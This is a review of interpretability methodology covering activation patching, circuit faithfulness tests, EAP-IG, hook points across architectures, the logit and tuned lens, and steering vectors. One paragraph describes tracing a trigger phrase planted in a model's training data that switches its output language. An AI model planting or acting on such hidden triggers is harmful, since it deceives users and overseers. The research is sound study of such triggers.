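Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever suitable replacements exist, measuring logit difference instead of probability, and patching single layers before trying a window of several. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn. These are sensible defaults, and the case against probability is strong because it follows from arithmetic. But their experiments covered models of at most 6 billion parameters, and some of the defaults take work to apply to each new model.

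Replacement requires both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens. The 145 pairs do for GPT-2, but some, like the names in IOI prompts, may need changing for a model that splits words differently. Adding noise avoids that problem, but the amount of noise has to change between models. Meng and colleagues reset it for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX to match the size of those models' embeddings. Setting the noise by a stated rule gives a researcher less freedom than searching for a level that produces a clear peak.

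The argument for logit difference should hold in most transformers. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, logits are roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component can easily shift a logit by a fixed amount. Probability may also work, depending on the model and the corruption, and a researcher can check by measuring the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

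Recent comparisons of metrics on other tasks found more agreement. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of important components in Llama-3.1-8B using KL divergence and a measure of internal similarity. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that logit difference performed about as well as a variant of KL divergence in tracing how steering affects refusals. Neither comparison included probability, the metric that failed on GPT-2.

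Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of how the choice of corruption affects results, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a Llama-type model whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. They corrupted the phrase with noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last token. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two corruptions differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Noise also made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and similar nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases.

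Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the structure of their circuit does not depend on the corruption, including a rise in the signal centred on layers 4 and 5. The evidence for the late layers is good, but the position of the rise is less certain because they compared only five layers, and with ordinary words nearly half the recovery had already happened by layer 3.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with the same type of noise and probability metric as Meng and colleagues. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar effect in early MLP layers, but Qwen models also showed a strong effect in early attention layers. However, when Choe and colleagues held the most important attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in its corrupted state, the effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer.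 A third test, which zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time, again pointed to attention.

They think the disagreement arises because the second test fails to suppress attention properly. But *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had reported a similar early-attention effect in GPT-J, also using noise, and its follow-up test suggested that attention was not an important part of factual recall. Since noise seems to disturb the earliest layers most, the Qwen result could reflect the architecture, the corruption or both. Repeating the experiment with replaced subjects instead of noise would help to separate the two explanations.

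The choice of corruption can matter for images too. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced image processing in vision-language models by corrupting images with either noise or blur. The correlation between a component's causal importance and its spatial alignment was weak for most models under both, but in LLaVA-NeXT it changed from slightly positive to slightly negative.

Two corruptions, three metrics and four window sizes (one, three, five or ten layers) already give 24 ways to run the same experiment on a new model. If a researcher reports only the combination that gives the sharpest peak, testing on new prompts may not reveal this choice, because the same settings may well produce the same peak again. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) usefully guards against selection bias by choosing layers on one set of facts and testing them on another. But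 both sets use the same corruption (noise of three standard deviations) and the same metric (logit difference), so the split can't show whether another corruption or metric would have led to different layers.

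## Experiments that change how circuits are tested and discovered

Activation patching picks out individual components, but a claim about a circuit also needs a faithfulness test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took circuits that other researchers had published and changed only the way of testing them. They describe an ablation test as a combination of six choices:

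1. The units into which the researcher divides the model, such as layers, attention heads or single neurons.
2. The parts to ablate, which can be nodes, edges or longer paths. A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge carries one component's output to one later component.
3. The replacement value, which can be zero, an average, noise, or the activation from another prompt (resample ablation).
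4. The token positions at which to ablate.
5. The direction, which means either removing information from a clean run or restoring it in a corrupted run.
6. Whether to intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier papers, and each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices. A faithfulness score of 80% in one paper may therefore not mean the same as 80% in another.

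### The same circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference, or 3.10 out of 3.56. (Unlike the formula that Mueller and colleagues use, this calculation does not subtract the score of an empty circuit.)

For this test, Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, replacing them with averages at the token positions that the circuit left out. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, and a node test leaves every connection between two of the circuit's heads intact, even those the circuit does not include. Miller and colleagues therefore ablated edges as well. A score of 100% would mean that the circuit matched the full model perfectly, but the median rose well above that, so the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues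 find this concerning because the edge test, at the circuit's own token positions, best fits what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

The score also fell when ablation used activations from another prompt instead of averages, although the drop was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position lowered it too. The score was higher for prompts that mention the right name second, and it rose with the number of prompts averaged.

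Even the order of two steps in the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. When Miller and colleagues took the percentage for each prompt first and averaged afterwards, the scores were substantially higher. Three invented prompts show how this can happen:

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Share recovered |
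|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 200% |

The average logit difference is 3.33 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 90%. But the average of the three per-prompt percentages is 118%. The circuit is off by 1 on every prompt, and on the third prompt that error is as large as the full model's logit difference. If the full model had scored 0.01 there and the circuit 1.01, that prompt would count as 10,100%. The average of the per-prompt percentages would be about 3,400%, while the percentage calculated from the average logit differences would be 89%.

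Miller and colleagues found such scores on real prompts, on some of which the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace these extremes mainly to division by a number close to zero. In two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the relative error was usually worst on prompts to which the full model responded weakly, but the absolute error tended to be smaller on those prompts. They also found that when the response is weak, the most important edges lose more of their contribution than the minor ones, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total.

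Wu and colleagues call this variation between prompts "largely benign". Their explanation fits the extreme scores well, though they tested circuits found by an algorithm, not the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. The explanation may not account for the ordinary spread in the IOI results, where scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

Reruns like these show how much a score depends on the test. They can't show that the original researchers chose a test in order to succeed, and for IOI there is some evidence that they didn't. Wang and colleagues said they replaced activations with averages rather than zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the usual size of an activation, and zero ablation had given noisy results. They also tested a smaller circuit that had a better faithfulness score than the one they chose, with a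 logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one did worse when they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. They also reported that a targeted search found sets of heads for which the larger circuit failed this comparison badly.

The docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function, is a similar case. Its discoverers ablated nodes by replacing their activations with those from another prompt. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead would have made the discoverers less confident in the circuit if they had kept those replacement values, and more confident if they had used average activations. Rerunning the experiments can't show which of these alternatives the discoverers tried before publishing.

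### How the ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether one kind of ablation is right and the others wrong. They used tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program instead of learned, so the correct circuit is known. One of these transformers reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the list y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

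One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses it only for each token's position, which doesn't depend on the letter. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another list therefore preserves the information the head uses, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero removes the positions and breaks the model, so the edge does count, even though the program is the same in both cases.

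Earlier researchers had used this model to test three discovery algorithms. Their answer key included the edge, which is correct under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it and seemed to get part of the circuit wrong. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match resample ablation and made all three algorithms score edges. Each then recovered the circuit perfectly.

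The same ambiguity exists in trained models. Averages over sentences with three unrelated names keep the information that a name should come next. A circuit that passes this test needs only to pick the right name, while under zero ablation it must also include whatever makes the model output a name at all. In a task where Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport out of three possibilities, ablating the whole model with averages left it right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. Ablating it with activations from another prompt left it right 0% of the time, because the other prompt was always about a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% in that test. (Its discoverers had wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

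Newer models can be just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, normally tests circuits with activations from a corrupted prompt. With average activations instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Someone who used averages to test both Llama models could conclude that the circuit had not carried over to the larger one, when a different ablation might have led to the opposite conclusion.

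Mueller and colleagues accept that the replacement prompt largely defines the task, so their benchmark fixes it for every example. They also measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that nobody can pick a favourable size. They calculate two scores from these measurements. One rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, above or below. A circuit that recovers 120% of the full model's performance gains on the first score and loses on the second. These fixed rules make results on different models comparable, but a good result shows only that a method works under them.

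### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The choices multiply when software also has to find the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one separately is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates an edge's importance from a single gradient. A gradient measures how fast the model's score changes when an activation changes slightly. EAP-IG works as follows:

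1. Run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, and record the output of every component.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings in m equal steps, from corrupted to clean. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.
3. At each step, calculate the gradient of the loss (the task metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of each component.
4. For an edge from component u to component v, average v's gradients over the steps and multiply by the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs.
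5. Average each edge's score over all prompts.
6. Build a circuit of a chosen size from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and discard any that lead nowhere or come from nowhere.
7. Replace the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones and measure faithfulness.

In symbols, the score from step 4 is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, L is the loss, and the sum runs over the m blended inputs.

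Blending helps where a single gradient gives a poor estimate of an edge's importance. Suppose the model's score equals an activation a up to a ceiling of 1, and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge an importance of 0. With five blending steps, a takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the importance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is still below the true effect of 1 but no longer zero.

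On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and sometimes much more faithful. On IOI, though, neither method exceeded a faithfulness of about 0.6 with logit difference as the metric, while circuits built from real patching effects soon passed 0.8.

### How much the discovered circuit varies

Most of these steps involve choices, such as which prompts and replacement values to use and how to combine scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied these choices on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 10 edges each, with 5 in common, have a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33.

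First they varied the data by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the discovery on each. Two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average, compared with 0.799 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead. Some of the instability exists even without approximation. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

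They also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. They tried seven combinations on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with a "median circuit" that represents the group. In the greater-than task, where the model completes a range of years with a later year, one EAP-IG circuit overlapped with the median circuit by only 0.086. That circuit was found by taking the median score over prompts instead of the sum, and by using activations from corrupted prompts instead of average activations. On IOI, the overlap was 0.071 for a variant that calculates gradients at the clean and corrupted ends but not at the steps between them.

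Méloux and colleagues conclude that the variants isolate different artifacts instead of converging on one circuit. The greater-than result is better evidence for this than the IOI result. The two greater-than circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so a researcher could have defended either one. They have 10 and 28 edges and share 3, but even if they had shared all 10, the overlap would have been only 0.36. The two IOI circuits have 9 and 6 edges and share 1, an overlap of 0.071. However, all seven IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they don't explain the behaviour.

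Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a smaller version of this check that rediscovers each circuit on three resampled datasets and reports the average overlap. But a fixed threshold can mislead when chance overlap is high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated discovery on the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, close to that threshold. For sparse models, though, random picks from the same candidates already overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

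Overlap is also a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits shared 58% of the components found in either. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

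A better estimate can reduce some of the variation. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, as if each activation changed at a steady pace between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's actual change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.5, by the total change of 10 and gets 5. CEAP gets 9 × 1 + 1 × 0, or 9, which is the true effect.

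They prove that when several branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks them by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and repeated circuit discovery in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, one prompt template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. So part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured probably comes from the estimator rather than the model. Researchers using CEAP still have to make other choices, such as the replacement values and the size of the circuit.

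### One task, several circuits

Wu and colleagues are less hopeful that circuits generalize across wordings. They identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the verb must match a singular or plural noun. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

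This result can be consistent with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues looked at single prompts. An average over a mixture of templates can stay stable even if each template uses its own circuit. Because circuits depend on the template, a researcher who ports a method and rewrites the prompts to suit the new model's tokens may find a different circuit even if the two models work in the same way.

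Li and Subramani (2026) measured how consistent circuits are across prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the top 10% of units, then formed a task circuit from the units that appeared for at least half the prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

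The consistent circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Whether a circuit looks consistent or specific therefore depends heavily on the size of its units, the first of the six choices Miller and colleagues listed.

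Li and Subramani also repeated the discovery with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different signal passed backwards through the network. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found overlapped by only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. However, the broad contrast between large and small units appeared with both methods, and again when they ablated with averages instead of zeros.

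A circuit with a high faithfulness score may contain one mechanism or several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset: addition, and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

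They then looked for the same problem inside single tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They compared 136 pairs of such variants across three models, and counted a circuit as failing on the other variant only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in the test sets. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 pairs neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. All these scores come from held-out prompts, so selection bias does not explain the failures, and more held-out prompts about the first object would not have revealed the failure on the eighth.

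Their remedy is to group prompts with similar edge scores and then find one circuit per group. This separated unrelated tasks cleanly. It also kept the variants largely apart in the 7 pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant, although the new circuits clearly explained different prompts in only four of these pairs. For the remaining 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups also split the smaller datasets into too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number by hand to match the number of variants they had built.

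## Finding the same hook point in a different architecture

A method cannot run on a new model until the researcher's code can find the activations that the method reads or changes. Hugging Face's Transformers library has code for most of the openly downloadable models the company hosts, but the same component can have different names in different architectures. The stack of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for GPT-2 stops with an error on Llama and the researcher has to fix it. Other differences produce no error, and the script runs but reads the wrong activations.

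### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally solved the naming problem by converting each supported architecture into a single transformer implementation, so the output of layer 5 had the same name in every model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, writes that every new architecture took a lot of work and that any departure from Hugging Face's version could introduce bugs. The conversion also takes extra memory, and Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, found that it scales badly with model size. Researchers who relied on the library could most easily port a method to small models that somebody had already converted.

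Some differences from the original models were deliberate. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention and MLP component. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector and then rescales the result. Since the mean gets removed anyway, TransformerLens by default removed it in advance, which would turn an activation of (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0). The model's predictions stayed the same apart from rounding, but a rule such as "the first number is above 2" would hold in the original model and fail in the converted one.

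TransformerLens version 3, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's own code and attaches uniform hook names across the 48 architectures it supports. According to its migration guide, it leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. Someone who repeats an older GPT-2 experiment with the new default can therefore get different values under the same hook name.

NNsight, the main alternative, has always run the original code. Its results match the original model exactly, but researchers have to deal with each architecture's names and with every update to the Transformers library. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, added a thin layer on top of NNsight that translates the names, so that `layers_output[5]` works on more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families. When a model loads, nnterp checks that:

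1. Each component's output has the expected shape.
2. Attention probabilities add up to 1.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves the order of cause and effect.

These checks caught a serious problem on the day it appeared. Starting with version 4.54 of the Transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tensor (a plain array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a container with that array as its first item). A script that took the first item of a layer's output now got the activations for only the first prompt in a batch instead of the whole batch, possibly without any error. If the script then added a steering vector, it would steer one prompt per batch, and the researcher might conclude that steering does not work on Llama. Dumas reports that the update silently broke many interpretability experiments but does not name them.

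The nnterp documentation suggests that an untested architecture is probably working correctly if it loads. Loading is reasonable evidence that the code reads an array of the right shape, but two different quantities can have the same shape. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, from TransformerLens, lists the hook `attn.hook_out` once as the output of attention and once as the residual stream after attention. Both arrays have the same dimensions, but the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers.

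If two architectures differ only in what they call a hook point, there is one correct match, so finding it gives the researcher no freedom to improve a result. Matching is harder when the computation itself differs, because the new model may have no exact counterpart to the old hook point.

### When "the output of layer 12" changes its meaning

Layer 12 is two thirds of the way through an 18-layer model but less than a sixth of the way through an 80-layer one. Matching layers by proportional depth accounts for this difference, but it may not help much in the later layers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) divided 14 models at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, then measured how similarly pairs of models arranged the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.875 before the dividing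 point and 0.274 after it. The high early figure is weak evidence that the models had learned the same thing, because in a separate comparison untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another and trained models scored 0.612.

The position of normalization changes the layer's output more directly. Write h for the residual stream and F for an attention or MLP component. The two common arrangements are:

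- **Pre-norm:** new h = h + F(LayerNorm(h))
- **Post-norm:** new h = LayerNorm(h + F(h))

In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the output of layer 12 is a running total that can grow from layer to layer. In a post-norm model, LayerNorm has just rescaled the layer's output, so the same steering strength may be too weak for one model and too strong for the other.

Some models also change the order of the components. GPT-2 runs attention first and then runs the MLP on the result, while Pythia and Phi-2 run both in parallel on the same input. A method that reads the residual stream between attention and the MLP has no true equivalent in Pythia or Phi-2. The code can add the attention output to the stream and return a vector, but the MLP never receives that vector.

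Attention heads can also share parts that were separate in GPT-2. A head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copies information from the values of the tokens that match. In GPT-2, each head has its own keys and values. In Liquid AI's LFM2 model family, the default configuration on Hugging Face has 32 attention heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The layer's output is still a residual stream, but replacing the keys of head 5 now affects four heads, so an experiment that isolated one head this way in GPT-2 can't be repeated unchanged.

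Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss has 128 by default, according to Hugging Face's *gpt oss* page. A router sends each token to a few experts, so different tokens at the same layer can pass through different networks. An average activation used for ablation mixes the outputs of several experts, and patching an earlier layer can change which experts a later layer uses.

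The router can also magnify rounding errors by sending a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that when Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, was run at reduced numerical precision, the absolute error in its logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible for a task like IOI, but it could matter for very small effects.

Tokenizers affect what a position means and which answer the researcher measures. For the target words "London" and "Lyon", nnterp may track the tokens "London" and "Lyo" when a space precedes the word, and "Lon" and "Ly" without the space. The probability of "Lon" includes other words that begin the same way, so it is not strictly comparable with the probability of "London".

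The tokenizer can change the test set, as with the names in IOI prompts. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a toolkit that normally drops any pair of clean and corrupted prompts whose token counts differ. On a set of harmful and harmless requests for a Qwen model, CircuitKIT dropped 69 of 334 pairs. A model with a different tokenizer could lose different pairs.

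Even after finding the right layer, a researcher may have to decide what counts as a neuron. CircuitKIT offers two hook points for MLPs, and both produce a "neuron-level" circuit. The default reads the vector that enters or leaves the MLP, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The other reads the MLP's hidden units, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these per layer.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

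The logit lens, a method from 2020, shows how much a successful port can depend on refitting. It estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A transformer normally gets its logits by normalizing the final residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W. The logit lens applies the same step early:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

This is equivalent to setting the later layers' contributions to zero. It needs no training, so a researcher can apply it to any model with this structure in a few lines of code.

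The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, where its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it worked poorly on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token, not a plausible next token. It also failed on the GPT-Neo family. An earlier fix for GPT-Neo applied the model's last layer before decoding, but on an example text the predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B were still unreadable before layer 21.

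One explanation is that models can represent the same information differently at different layers. Suppose the unembedding matrix reads evidence for "Rome" from the first number in a vector and evidence for "Paris" from the second. If layer 12 stores its evidence for "Paris" in the first number, its activation might be (3, 0), and the logit lens would output "Rome". Swapping the two numbers would change the output to "Paris".

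Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns corrections of this kind. For every layer ℓ, it has a translator, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Aℓ · h + bℓ)

They trained each translator to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction, while keeping the model fixed. For GPT-2 small, each translator has about 590,000 learned parameters, for a total of roughly 7 million across all 12 layers. Training used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

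The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens on all the model families tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues then used it to repeat an earlier logit-lens experiment on three models where that method had been unusable. As in the earlier work, misleading examples in the prompt affected predictions from intermediate layers less than those from the final layer.

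Did the method transfer, then, or did the researchers refit it? The training recipe transferred, with some adjustments, but each model needed new translators. The recipe also varied between model families:

| Models | Final layer included in the lens? | Text used for training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | The Pile, a public collection, as a substitute |
| GPT-Neo | Yes | The model's own validation text |
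| OPT | No | The model's own validation text, with help from its developers |
| BLOOM | Tested both ways | The Pile, as a substitute |
| Pythia | No | The model's own validation text |

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" leaves out OPT 350M because it is a post-norm model, which neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens was designed for. It also reduces the learning rate from 1.0 to 0.25 whenever the lens includes the final layer. These changes are modest, and the evaluation used separate text, so selection bias can't explain much of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens. The improvement comes almost entirely from fitting the lens to each model.

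Such fitting could make the lens extract information that the model never uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the activations that most affected the lens and removed them from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is strong evidence that, in that model, the lens relies on information the model also uses. However, they ran their causal tests on Pythia models, not on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models that most needed the repair.

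They also trained translators on LLaMA 13B and applied them, without refitting, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers had made by training LLaMA further. On ordinary text, the mismatch with Vicuna's final predictions was at most 0.3 bits per byte larger than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, there was no significant difference. The translators carried over to a close relative with the same architecture, which is a much narrower claim than carrying over from GPT-2 to BLOOM.

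A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that Anthropic's J-lens, a newer attempt to correct for differences between layers, did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already works well on GPT-2, so this result is weak evidence about whether the J-lens helps on models such as BLOOM. The choice of model also matters for methods that build on the logit lens, such as DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers to improve a model's answers.

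### What "tested across model families" covers

CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, is clearer than most software about where its methods have been tried. Six of its 13 circuit-discovery algorithms are in a "stable" tier, which Seth and colleagues say they tested across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The other seven are in a "research" tier, validated only on GPT-2 with the IOI task. A researcher who uses one of those seven on a Llama model is running a new experiment, even though the software accepts the model's name.

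Methods in the stable tier are still supported by different kinds of evidence. Seth and colleagues compared all six algorithms only on GPT-2 small. Their main comparison across families used EAP-IG alone, on six models and two tasks. The code for contextual decomposition, another stable method, only approximately handles how newer architectures encode token positions and MLPs in which one signal controls how much of another passes through. As a result, it doesn't run exactly the same algorithm on Llama as on GPT-2.

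Seth and colleagues write that discovery and evaluation "generalize for free" because TransformerLens standardizes the hooks. This is true of the code, since EAP-IG ran on all six models with only the model name changed, but the results varied more. Each circuit kept about 70% of the model's components. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with those from corrupted prompts, the circuits recovered between 91% and 100% of the behaviour. When they set those activations to zero instead, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. The lowest figure came from Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where the circuit had recovered 100% in the corrupted-prompt test but scored only 1.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size.

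## Steering methods tried on many models, with original and with retuned settings

Da Silva and colleagues measured how much a steering method's success on a new model can depend on retuning. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For one method, they report results both with settings close to the original ones and after a wide search for settings on each model.

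### Function vectors and task vectors

Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, replace the examples in a prompt. A language model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" will usually continue with "Lima", because the examples show that the task is to name the capital. The prompt "Peru:" doesn't include that information, so the vector supplies it through the model's activations.

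Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. A researcher builds and uses one as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten examples of the task, and average each attention head's output over those prompts.
2. Run it on prompts whose examples are random pairs, which don't reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how far this restores the right answer. Repeat for every head.
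3. Add up the averages of the n heads with the largest effects.
4. Multiply the sum by a strength λ and add it to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a prompt without examples.

If ā is a head's average output and h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, then

v = sum of ā over the n chosen heads

new h = h + λv

Task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023, are simpler. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with five examples and copies the residual stream at one layer, then substitutes that copy at the same layer when running the model on a prompt without examples. The only setting to choose is the layer.

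Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: giving a word's antonym, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital, and translating between English and four other languages in both directions. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples and no vector. If a model gets 80% right with five examples and 60% with the vector, the vector has recovered 75% of its five-example accuracy.

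In GPT-J, the model Todd and colleagues had studied most closely, the vector hardly improved with more than about 10 heads. Da Silva and colleagues used a default strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads (2 or 64 in models above 14 billion parameters). Their full search covered 2 to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that passed each level of recovery.

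| Performance recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The full search includes the default settings, so every pair that succeeds by default also succeeds after the search. At the 90% level, the search added 32 of the 52 percentage points, so about three fifths of the successes appear only after retuning. At the 50% level, about two fifths do.

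### What the search contributed

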